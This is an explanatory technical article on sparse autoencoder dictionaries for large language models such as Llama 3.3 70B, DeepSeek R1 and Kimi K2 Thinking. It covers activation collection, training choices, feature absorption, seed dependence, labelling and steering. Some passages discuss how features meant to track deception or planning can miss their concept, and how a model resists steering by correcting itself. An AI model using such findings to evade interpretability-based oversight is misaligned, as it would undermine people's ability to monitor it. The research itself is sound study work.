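| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 32 | 14,336 | 8 billion | 115 TB |

He and colleagues count two bytes per token of text, so for Llama 3.1 8B the activations take 4,096 times as much space as the text. A model's vector size doesn't grow in proportion to its parameter count. Kimi K2 Thinking has about 14 times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, but its vectors are slightly shorter, according to its model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Storage per token is therefore no higher for the largest models, although they need more tokens.

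The vectors have to be shuffled before training because tokens from the same document produce similar vectors, and training on them in order would fit the dictionary to one document at a time. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in groups of about a million vectors. For Llama 3.3 70B, each group would take up 16 GB. They guessed that a perfect shuffle wouldn't help much but didn't test this.

Google saved its activations to disk. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage also let the team retrain dictionaries with new settings at any time. The disks have to be fast, because training a single dictionary for Gemma 2 9B requires reading more than a gibibyte per second.

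He and colleagues, working at a university, did not save activations to disk. Their model fills a buffer in memory, and the dictionary trains on vectors drawn from it at random. The model refills the buffer once half of it has been used. They estimate that saving the activations first would have required about 2 TB of storage and a disk speed of at least 500 MB per second. The drawback is that training a second dictionary of a different width for the same layer requires running the model over the text again.

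Streaming activations straight into dictionary training works less well as the model grows, because larger models produce activations more slowly. Google trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on about 91,000 vectors per second, using eight TPU chips (processors built for machine learning). Goodfire's eight-GPU machines collected 14,000 vectors per second from Kimi K2 Thinking. The hardware and vector lengths differ, so the comparison is rough, but training fed directly by one Goodfire machine would sit idle much of the time. Goodfire saved the Kimi activations to disk and can train further dictionaries on them without running the model again.

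### How Goodfire collected 3 billion activations overnight

A simple script that runs the model and saves a layer's activations would be far too slow for Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire estimates that this approach would process 100 tokens per second, so 3 billion tokens would take about 350 days. Goodfire instead modified SGLang, an open-source inference server that runs a language model at high speed for many requests at once.

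Inference servers get much of their speed from rearranging the work, which makes it hard to match each activation vector to its token. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch and processes long texts in separate pieces. It also splits each layer's calculation across eight GPUs, so at times no single GPU holds the complete residual-stream vector.

Goodfire made three choices that kept its changes to SGLang small:

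- It copied the vector just after each layer's MLP had added its output. By then the GPUs have merged their partial results, so there was nothing to piece together.
- It only had the model read finished text. Reading is much faster than writing, because the model can process all the tokens of a text at once but has to write them one at a time.
- It did without CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that mostly speed up writing.

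Copying activations directly from the GPU to main memory makes the GPU wait. Goodfire therefore first copies each vector to a reserved area on the same GPU, which is quick, and a separate process moves the data to main memory while the model keeps running. Another process groups the vectors by source text, records each one's text and position, compresses everything and writes it to disk. A sparse autoencoder can train without those records, but they are needed to look up the texts that activate a feature, and automatic labelling depends on those texts.

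Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations. Ten machines processed 140,000 per second, enough to get through 3 billion tokens in just under six hours. The activations take up 43 TB uncompressed, and Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression. The run used roughly 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, or roughly 25 times as long.

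The six hours cover only running Kimi K2 Thinking over existing text to collect activations. They don't include training the dictionary, for which Goodfire gives no hardware or time. If the model also generated some of the training text, such as its own chains of thought, that was a separate and slower job.

Goodfire has published much less about its work on R1. Its announcement mentions a custom inference engine and training infrastructure that operate at the scale of half a trillion parameters, but does not specify the hardware, speed or number of tokens. An outside group trying to repeat the work would learn more from the Kimi account.

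### What a mixture of experts changes

R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, a router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds their combined output to the residual stream. The residual stream still has one vector of the usual length per token, so a sparse autoencoder trained on it needs no changes.

Kimi K2 Thinking uses about 32 billion parameters for any one token, but the next token may need different experts, so all of its trillion parameters have to stay in memory.

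The residual stream can also be narrow for the model's size. Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model has a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, the same as the ordinary Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* includes extra-wide dictionaries for its mixture-of-experts models to capture finer distinctions, with 16 times as many features per dimension as Goodfire's mathematics dictionary for R1. If mixture-of-experts models such as R1 represent more concepts per dimension, as Alibaba's choice suggests, Goodfire's dictionary will have merged or missed many of them.

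The individual experts in a mixture-of-experts model are harder to study. A dictionary for the residual stream is trained only on their combined output, added to the outputs of earlier layers, so it can't show which expert contributed what. To find out, researchers would also have to record the router's choices or capture each expert's output separately.

The second option requires much more storage. Kimi K2 Thinking has 384 experts in each of 60 layers, or 23,040 in total, plus one shared expert per layer that processes every token. The router selects 8 of the 384 for each token, so saving their separate outputs at one layer for 3 billion tokens would take about 344 TB, eight times the 43 TB needed to save one vector per token. An average expert would process one token in 48, or about 62 million of the 3 billion, and a rarely selected expert would process far fewer.

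*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study the experts in mixture-of-experts models and reports that they specialize in narrow ways that people can understand. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also interprets these models one expert at a time. Testing such claims with Goodfire's published features for R1 and Kimi would require a record of which experts the router chose.

### Training, and the choice of width

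Goodfire's Llama dictionary is small enough to train on one GPU once the activations have been collected. The encoder has 65,536 × 8,192 weights, about 537 million, and the decoder has the same number. The thresholds and the constant vector add 73,728 numbers, for a total of 1,073,815,552. At 32 bits each, they take up 4.295 GB, which matches the 4.3 GB file of 32-bit weights on Hugging Face. Training with Adam, the usual optimizer, needs about four times as much memory, roughly 17 GB, because it also stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter.

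Dictionaries with widths like Anthropic's would need far more memory. For Llama 3.3 70B's activations, a dictionary of 1,048,576 features would take 69 GB to store and about 275 GB during training. One of 33,554,432 features would have 550 billion parameters, almost eight times as many as Llama, and would take 2.2 TB before any training overhead.

Wide dictionaries also need more text, because each feature learns only from the tokens on which it fires. If the Llama dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, with 121 features active per token, each of its 65,536 features would fire about 920,000 times on average. With the same number active per token, the average would fall to about 58,000 for a million features and about 1,800 for 34 million. Rare features would fire only a small fraction as often. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their narrowest dictionaries and 16 billion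 for those with a million features.

Goodfire would therefore have struggled to train millions of features well on the chat data it had. It also had a reason to prefer fewer features, since it found that narrow dictionaries steer better. But narrow dictionaries are worse for finding rare concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a feature for Brexit in a dictionary of 131,072 features, while the closest match in their smaller dictionaries covered historical movements in general.

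Goodfire also changed its rule for choosing active features between releases. For Llama 3 8B, it used ReLU with the L1 penalty, because TopK and a similar method seemed to produce some features that fired very often. The configuration file for R1's mathematics dictionary sets k to 128, which suggests TopK. He et al. found that with TopK, features could stay inactive for the first third of training. They avoided this by starting with 4,096 active features per token, equal to the length of the activation vector, and reducing this to 50 over the first 10% of training steps.

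### Checking the result

The standard checks on a dictionary are L0 and how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. Goodfire calls the second one fidelity, but its formula gives the share of performance lost, so 0 is a perfect score. In its announcement of the Llama dictionaries, Goodfire reports an L0 of 121 for the 70B model and 91 for the 8B model. It says it also measured fidelity but doesn't give the scores.

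Variance explained, the other common measure, can be badly misleading in large models. Many of them produce massive activations, a few enormous values that often sit on the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary can rebuild that direction almost perfectly, score very well, and still miss much of everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the rest is approximately

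(unexplained share of the total) / (1 − w)

For Llama 3.1 8B, w is 0.969, so the factor is about 32. A dictionary that explains 99% of the total variance would leave about 32% of the variance outside w unexplained. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside w unexplained.

Excluding the first token nearly eliminates the problem in Llama 3.1 8B, lowering that direction's share from 97% to 3%. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both left the start-of-text token out of training. Goodfire can't drop every special token, because it believes many of the features useful for steering fire on them. On its map of the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, features for special tokens sit apart from the others. Goodfire suggested this might be because those tokens' vectors are large.

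R1's mathematics dictionary may depend more on its random starting point than Llama's does, because it appears to use TopK. When Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B from different random starting points, 97% of the 50 most important features recurred with ReLU and an L1 penalty, against 56% with TopK. Their dictionaries were small and trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so the percentages may not carry over. Leaving out the first token may also not be enough for R1, because Goodfire found unusually strong activations towards the end of the stock phrase that begins R1's reasoning.

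## What the features represent and how much they miss

Goodfire introduced its Llama dictionary with a map of the features. It made the map with UMAP, an algorithm that arranges long vectors on a flat surface so that similar ones mostly land close together. Goodfire pointed out clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics and programming, and one whose features distinguish kinds of behaviour, such as cognitive biases. A cluster about names includes placeholders, citations and name prefixes, and a large, detailed cluster covers letters and sounds.

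Goodfire picked these clusters because it found them interesting, and says there is much more to discover. It doesn't report how many of the 65,536 features belong to a cluster a person could name. The clusters cover a wide range of subjects for a dictionary trained only on chat, but because of how they were chosen, they don't show what a typical feature is like.

The behaviour cluster matters most for safety work. Its labels draw fine distinctions between types of behaviour, but Goodfire cautions that it hadn't checked whether the features have distinct effects on the model. Two neighbouring features with slightly different labels could represent one concept that the dictionary learned twice.

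Features for special tokens and for phrases that recur in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, lie away from the main body of the map. One reason may be that special tokens have large vectors. Another, Goodfire suggests, is that the model and the dictionary may have memorized text they saw so often, which would change how they represent it.

For R1, Goodfire reports many features for behaviours central to reasoning, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another. It presents five features from the general-reasoning dictionary (15204, 24186, 18911, 17462 and 12281), which it calls curated, and names two more, "Division" and "Answer Quickly", in its steering examples. If that dictionary has 28,672 features, like the mathematics one, these seven are about 0.02% of it. A random sample, which anyone could read using Goodfire's databases of activating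 texts, would be a fairer test.

Reading a feature's strongest examples is a particularly weak way to identify reasoning features. Models often announce a change of approach with a stock word such as "Wait", so a feature that responds only to the word would have nearly the same strongest examples as a feature for backtracking. Telling them apart requires running R1 on text that uses "wait" in another context, such as a sentence about a bus stop, or text that changes approach without the word. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025) avoids some of the hand-picking by selecting reasoning features with an automatic score. It studies a smaller model from the R1 family and finds such features only after the model's reasoning training.

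### How the labels are written and scored

Goodfire described how it labels features for Llama 3 8B and says its methods for the 70B model were broadly the same. For each live feature, Goodfire collects texts that end at a token on which the feature fired, sampling from the whole range of activation strengths, not just the strongest. Anthropic's Claude then writes a label for what the texts have in common.

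To score a label, Goodfire gives it to a language model with two texts, one that activates the feature and one that doesn't, and asks which text activates the feature. The score is the share of correct answers, so random guessing would get about 50%. A vague label can score well, since "medicine" would be enough to separate a text about drug doses from one about football.

Goodfire therefore added a harder test. It finds the ten features whose labels are most similar to that of the feature being tested, then shows the language model one text from the tested feature and three distractors. It repeats this ten times, and random guessing scores 25%. Goodfire reports that its labels can distinguish even similar features in the 8B model, but its posts give no label scores for the 70B dictionary.

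The labelling method struggles with some of the features that matter most to the model's behaviour. These often fire on special tokens, on punctuation or at turning points in a reply, and Claude tends to label them as features for those tokens. For example, a feature that fires on the marker opening the assistant's turn might encode the style the reply should have, but get a label about the marker. That label could still score well, because both tests measure only whether a label predicts when a feature fires, not whether it describes what the feature does. Goodfire suggests writing labels from the effects of turning a feature up or down.

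### Two features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia generates its own labels for the Llama dictionary with a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The site also lists the tokens that each feature's direction makes more or less likely to come next. These lists are rough guides for layer 50 because the model's 30 remaining layers can change the result.

| | Feature 34001 | Feature 45033 |
|---|---|---|
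| Label | "release of versions and dates" | "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" |
| Share of tokens on which it fires | 0.019% | 0.158% |
| Some of the tokens it promotes | .Release, hold, _notes, 068, es, Notes, date | em, bery, ahn, ility, ony, bers, ex |
| Some of the tokens it suppresses | uxt, reme, alc, feathers | l, o, ern, r, er |

With 121 features active per token, the average feature fires on about 0.18% of tokens, so feature 34001 is rare and feature 45033 is close to average. Neuronpedia built its pages from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens. If the percentages come from that sample, feature 34001 fired about 240 times and feature 45033 about 2,000 times.

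The first label suits the promoted tokens ".Release", "_notes", "Notes" and "date", but it doesn't obviously suit "hold", "068" and "es". Neuronpedia calls its labelling method "np_acts-logits-general", which suggests that Gemini saw the promoted tokens as well as the activating texts. If so, the label fits the tokens partly because Gemini used them to write it, which makes the fit weaker evidence that the label is right.

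The second label lists a fashion brand and the words for a set of teeth (in German), electric bicycles, and trees (in French). Neuronpedia shows no score for it. Each word has a "b" in the middle, and several of the promoted fragments complete a word after a "b", as in "Bahn", "ability" and "ebony". The feature may respond to the letter "b" inside a word, which would put it with Goodfire's letters and sounds. But it suppresses "l", "r" and "er", which also often follow a "b", and this counts against the guess. Running words with and without a "b" through the dictionary on Neuronpedia would be a quick test. If the guess is right, the feature has a clear meaning and the label is a poor description of it.

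Other pages vary as much. Neuronpedia labels feature 65279 "running large models", and the feature promotes tokens including "model", "models" and the Chinese word for model. Features 978 and 44875 have no label and may be dead or among those that Goodfire removed. Without scores for a random sample of features, nobody can tell which of these pages is typical.

### No published reconstruction figures

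Goodfire has published no reconstruction error, variance explained or recovered loss for its 70B or 671B dictionaries. Its announcement of the Llama dictionaries, the model card and the R1 configuration file give the number of active features but not how much of the model's activity those features account for.

The model card for EleutherAI's *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* reports in one sentence that its 15 transcoders leave between 1% and 37% of variance unexplained. The fraction varies this much even though all 15 have the same width and training text, so a figure from one layer is a poor guide to another, let alone to layer 50 of a much larger model.

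Model size alone doesn't explain why the figures are missing. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) plots the reconstruction loss of sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. Each autoencoder has only 8,192 features, the same as the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so it can't represent more concepts than that.

Anyone with the hardware to run Llama 3.3 70B could measure Goodfire's public dictionary. The result would be slightly worse than for Goodfire's own version, unless all the features removed before release were dead. It would also depend on the formula. He and colleagues define explained variance as

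EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Variance normally measures distance from the average, but here the denominator is the full squared length of x, so the decoder's constant vector c can raise the score just by matching the average activation. If the average accounted for half of the squared length, a dictionary with no active features could score about 0.5. Two figures called "explained variance" may therefore not be comparable.

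The choice of test text also affects the scores. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries trained on a single domain with Google's general-purpose ones, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The specialized dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity. R1's mathematics dictionary may likewise do well on mathematics, but that score would be weak evidence of how it handles other text.

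Goodfire attributes what its dictionaries miss partly to limited training text and partly to sparse autoencoders in general, which have yet to reconstruct activations completely. It leaves open whether the model contains features that no sum of directions can express, and notes early evidence that training at a larger scale won't by itself close the gap.

### Splitting and absorption

Even a dictionary with an excellent reconstruction score can divide concepts in awkward ways. One is feature splitting, where a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, as Anthropic's did for San Francisco. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because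 a person can find both features and use them together. He and colleagues confirmed splitting in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features.

Llama 3 8B also has what Goodfire calls "echo" features, which fire on similar inputs. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage them, since two features of strength ½ add the same penalty as one of strength 1. Goodfire found that turning up one of them is usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing it often requires turning down several.

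Feature absorption is harder to spot. It occurs when one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are p and c, two perpendicular vectors of length 1. The vector for the word "short" is then p + c. A dictionary could represent it with two features, each with a strength of 1, at a penalty of 2λ, or with a single feature in the direction of p + c, with a strength of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both rebuild the vector exactly, so training favours the single feature, which has the lower penalty.

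The "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on "short". Its encoder can do this with the vector p − c, which gives a score of 1 for an ordinary word beginning with S and 0 for "short". The feature looks like a detector for the letter S but misses "short". TopK creates a similar incentive without a sparsity penalty, because merging the two features frees one of the k places for another feature.

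Chanin and colleagues showed this first with four artificial features. The dictionary recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one of them could fire only alongside another.

They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One feature at layer 3 was a fairly good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many cases it catches). It didn't fire on "short", but a feature for that word did. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information that the word starts with S. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on the model's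 ability to name the first letter.

The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity didn't eliminate it. None of the Gemma dictionaries performed as well as a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. The researchers warn that absorption could make features unreliable for tracking deception or bias.

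Goodfire noticed that its cluster for letters and sounds would be a natural place to look for absorption in Llama 3.3 70B, but didn't report testing for it. Goodfire could repeat the first-letter experiment there almost unchanged.

### Features that miss their own concept

Absorption is one way a feature can miss examples of its concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures such misses whatever their cause. Tian, Tian and Hu gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The method doesn't use feature labels, so a bad label can't lower the result.

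Most features in the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries had high sensitivity, with averages of 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. But a feature with a good label can still miss half or more of the cases it should catch. In the million-feature dictionary examined most closely, 1,347 of the sampled features scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

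The new texts might have been bad imitations, so the researchers had people judge them without knowing where they came from. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

The averages may be too favourable. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped firing when a text was shortened, which together made up 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. Features for deception or planning seem likely to depend on long context, so the exclusions could have removed the kind that matters most for safety.

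The Llama dictionary has 65,536 features, the width that scored well on Gemma. Its L0 of 121 is fairly high, and higher L0 also went with better sensitivity. But ReLU dictionaries did worst on Gemma 2 2B, and Goodfire started from a ReLU design from Anthropic when it built its Llama dictionaries.

### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI tested how much the seed matters. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features with different seeds on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired each feature in one dictionary with its best match in the other, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

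Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were wider or had more active features per token, and more when they were trained longer. Even among nine dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

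Some of the features without a match were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a test where guessing scores 0.5. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary fired on single characters inside longer words. A dictionary can therefore lack a readable feature just because it started from a different seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

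Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found features to be more stable. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the 42%, because they matched features by decoder direction alone and used the residual stream of a different model.

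They also compared features that appeared in nearly every run with those that appeared in almost none. The unstable features fired less often, but even when four times as many were removed to compensate, the reconstruction and the model's predictions suffered far less than when stable ones were removed. As a group, though, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space from run to run, so the dictionaries seem to capture the same structure but divide it up differently.

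Labels mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features, compared with 11% of stable ones. If Neuronpedia's feature 45033 responds to a "b" inside a word, it is the type of feature that was least likely to reappear in GPT-2. Goodfire's cluster for letters and sounds may also be less reproducible than its clusters for physics or medicine, but nobody has published a second Llama 3.3 70B dictionary at the same layer to check.

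Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, as Delisle and Tan did.

The models in these studies are much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, except for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size is unpublished.

| Problem | Models where researchers showed it | Dictionary widths |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3 Sonnet | about 16,000 to 34 million |
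| Absorption | Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B | about 16,000 and 65,000 for Gemma |
| Low sensitivity | Pythia 160M, Gemma 2 2B | about 4,000 to 1 million |
| Dependence on seeds | Pythia 160M, GPT-2, Llama 3 8B | about 16,000 to 131,000 |

Absorption comes from the training objective and from the way concepts nest inside one another, so it probably occurs in larger models as well. Dictionaries trained from different seeds also overlapped less in Llama 3 8B than in the smaller models, though the Llama dictionaries were wider. Goodfire's dictionaries probably have all four problems, but their severity is unknown.

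### What 65,536 features can test

Researchers could test Anthropic's claim about abstract concepts on Llama 3.3 70B, as long as the concepts are common. They could choose a feature, enter descriptions of its concept in several languages on Neuronpedia, and count how often it fires. They could also enter unrelated texts to see whether it fires when it shouldn't. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't take images, so they couldn't test the most striking part of the Golden Gate Bridge result, that the feature also fired on pictures.

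A successful test is good evidence for that concept. A failed one would be much harder to interpret, because the dictionary might be too narrow, Goodfire might have removed the feature, or the concept might be represented at another layer. Absorption could also have split the concept across more specific features, or a dictionary trained with another seed might have found it. Anthropic also hand-picked its examples, but it graded how well the activations matched the description for some of them. Goodfire's posts on the 70B model include no such grading, so the public evidence for abstract features in that model is weaker than for Claude 3 Sonnet.

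The claim about width mostly can't be tested on this model, because Goodfire released only one width for it. Researchers could still check one prediction of Anthropic's rule, that a concept appearing about once in 65,000 tokens has roughly an even chance of having its own feature. They could count how often the names of cities, animals and chemical elements appear in LMSYS-Chat-1M and see how many of the names near that frequency have a feature. But this would test the rule at only one dictionary size, and the claim is that the threshold changes as dictionaries grow.

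A second dictionary for layer 50, trained on the same conversations but with several times as many features, would allow a real comparison. Besides counting the newly covered concepts, the comparison would need to test how reliably features activate when their concepts are present, because in Gemma 2 2B the features in wider dictionaries more often failed to activate on their concepts.

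## Steering Llama 3.3 70B, and how the model sometimes corrects itself

A single dictionary is enough to test Anthropic's claim that steering a feature changes a model's behaviour in line with the feature's label. Goodfire published a steering demonstration on Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024. In 2026 a group outside Goodfire used the same dictionary to study what happens when steering pulls the model away from the user's question.

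### Pirate speech and the Andromeda Galaxy

Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B to describe the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature that makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire repeated the question with the feature at a range of strengths, and Claude rated each answer from 0 to 100 on how coherent and pirate-like it was.

At a strength of 0.4, a few elements of pirate speech appeared. At about 0.5 the style changed completely, and Claude's rating rose sharply. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1 many were wrong, and the model gave measurements in nautical units such as knots, on a scale far too small for a galaxy. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, but Claude still rated the answer highly.

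The feature controls the style, but only a narrow range of strengths is useful. Below 0.5 the answer barely sounds like a pirate, and somewhere between 0.6 and 1 its description of a galaxy becomes unreliable. Goodfire doesn't define the unit of strength, but its earlier tool for Llama 3 8B capped each feature at the highest strength seen in the sample texts. If 1 means that maximum here too, the answer became inaccurate at a strength the feature can reach in ordinary text, far below the ten times the maximum that Anthropic used for the Golden Gate Bridge.

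Goodfire describes the way steering damages factual recall as unknown. The arithmetic of steering suggests two candidates. Suppose a later layer looks up a fact by reading the activation along some direction g. After steering, it reads

g · x' = g · x + α(g · d)

so the error grows in proportion to α, and it is largest for concepts whose directions lie close to the pirate feature's. That would fit the knots. The other candidate is that Llama's layers rescale the vector to a standard length before reading it, so a large addition shrinks everything else. If αd is as long as x and perpendicular to it, everything the model had written there before shrinks to 1/√2, or 71%, of its former size.

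Other steering methods damage knowledge too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports tests on Llama 3.3 70B with directions that don't come from a dictionary. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was the most sensitive to steering of three capability benchmarks. One method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points in its worst case, when steering towards honesty. Much of the drop came from steering neutral text that needed no correction, and the same method did little harm when steering towards compassion. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds a similar divide between style and knowledge. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowing about them. Steered answers also scored 44 for staying on topic, against 79 and 82 for two kinds of prompting.

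### What the judge was scoring

Goodfire had asked Claude only about coherence and pirate style, and the answer at 1.4 was both coherent and pirate-like. Goodfire suggests adding a question about facts, or scoring facts separately, and warns that such tests may have other undiscovered flaws.

To check the quality of the released dictionary, Goodfire steered the model towards behaviours such as melancholy, anxiety and pirate speech, on prompts that included greetings, creative writing and knowledge questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each response from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance to the task. Here too, Goodfire doesn't mention checking accuracy, even for the knowledge questions, so a feature that made the model's answers wrong could still pass.

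AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, has a stricter formula but also leaves out truth. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the target concept. The overall score is

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets an overall score of 0, so good prose can't make up for a missing concept. But a fluent, on-topic answer that mentions pirates throughout could be entirely false and still get full marks if the judge doesn't count errors against the instruction score.

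Judges also score some answers too low. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found AxBench answers that had received 0 for the target concept even though they clearly contained it or something very close to it. They also had a small group of Danish students rate some answers. The students were somewhat more generous on some scores, but the trial was too small to establish whether the judge favours one steering method over another.

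### Steering against a plain instruction

The forum post *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares Goodfire's steering with simply asking the model for the same behaviour. The tests, run in January 2025, covered Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B on ten goals, such as "be professional" and "be creative", with 30 prompts for each goal. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour, with a behaviour score of 3 meaning no change.

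Adding the goal to the end of the prompt matched or beat steering alone on most goals and did not reduce coherence. AutoSteer, the Goodfire tool that picked features from a description, lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Combining the prompt with AutoSteer changed behaviour the most, by a margin of about 0.4 points, but lowered coherence by a similar amount. In one failure, the model was steered towards creativity, and its story about a magical forest broke down into a string of words like "ideas", "creative" and "magical".

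The author calls this a week-long project whose numbers are only a rough guide, and Goodfire's tools have since changed. AutoSteer wrote examples with and without the behaviour, found features that told them apart, and tuned their strengths. A simpler method searched the feature labels for the ten closest matches and let Llama 3.3 70B pick three. The simpler method did better on both scores on the 70B model, so some of AutoSteer's poor results came from its choice of features or strengths rather than from the dictionary.

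For Llama 3 8B, Goodfire had used another way of finding features to steer, based on the reply the model was already writing. Write π for the score the model gives its chosen next token and π̄ for the average score over all tokens. The effect of feature i is then approximately

Aᵢ = Σₜ ∂(π − π̄) / ∂fᵢ(xₜ)

where the sum runs over every earlier token t. Goodfire offered users the features with the largest sums. Summing over tokens worked much more reliably than taking the largest single value. Subtracting the average keeps out features that merely raise the score of many tokens at once.

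### Why steering and classification favour different dictionaries

Researchers steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, which works only if the model responds to that direction. When they use a feature as a classifier, they only read its strength, and it needs to fire on every example of a concept and nowhere else. Goodfire recommends narrow, sparse dictionaries from middle layers for steering and expects wider ones from early or late layers to suit classification.

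Goodfire gives no figures for this and doesn't explain it, but known problems with wide dictionaries might. A wide dictionary splits concepts into fragments, and turning up one fragment may produce only part of the behaviour. Each feature also gets fewer training examples, so it may be readable but too undertrained to steer with. A classifier for a rare concept needs one of these specific features, whether or not the feature is useful for steering. As for the layers, by the middle a model probably already represents what a text is about, and many layers remain through which a change can affect the output.

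Other groups' results only partly support the advice. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares many dictionaries on how understandable their features are and how well those features steer the model. The two were weakly correlated (Kendall's τ of about 0.30), so if two of the dictionaries are picked at random, the more understandable one also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in sparse dictionaries and sometimes negative in dense ones. Understandable features therefore seem more likely to steer well when the dictionary is sparse, which is a narrower claim than Goodfire's.

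Jørgensen and Hansen tested sparsity more directly on Gemma 2 9B and found that it made little difference. They focused on choosing features well, measuring how often each one fired in posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and matching it to the tags users had given those posts. On AxBench, features chosen this way steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, for tags from several forums, whereas an earlier study had found sparse autoencoders far behind. Prompting still did better than either.

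Their main dictionaries had about 131,000 features, or 37 per dimension of Gemma's residual stream, compared with eight per dimension in Goodfire's Llama dictionary. A wide dictionary can evidently work well for steering if someone picks the right features. Goodfire may prefer narrow dictionaries partly because picking the right features is harder when there are more to choose from.

Goodfire thinks one design might eventually serve both purposes. It would read all layers at once and use nested features, so people could use the first few thousand as a narrow dictionary and the full set as a wide one.

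### Restarting in the middle of an answer

Steering even a well-chosen feature may not have a lasting effect. Suppressing a behaviour in Llama 3 8B often meant turning down several features, and Goodfire suspected the cause was self-repair, in which later layers restore what an intervention removed. Self-repair isn't visible in the output, but Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself in the text it writes while being steered.

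In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama how to calculate a probability while turning up a feature for positions of the human body. Its answer began with standing, sitting and lying down. Then, with the steering still on, the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

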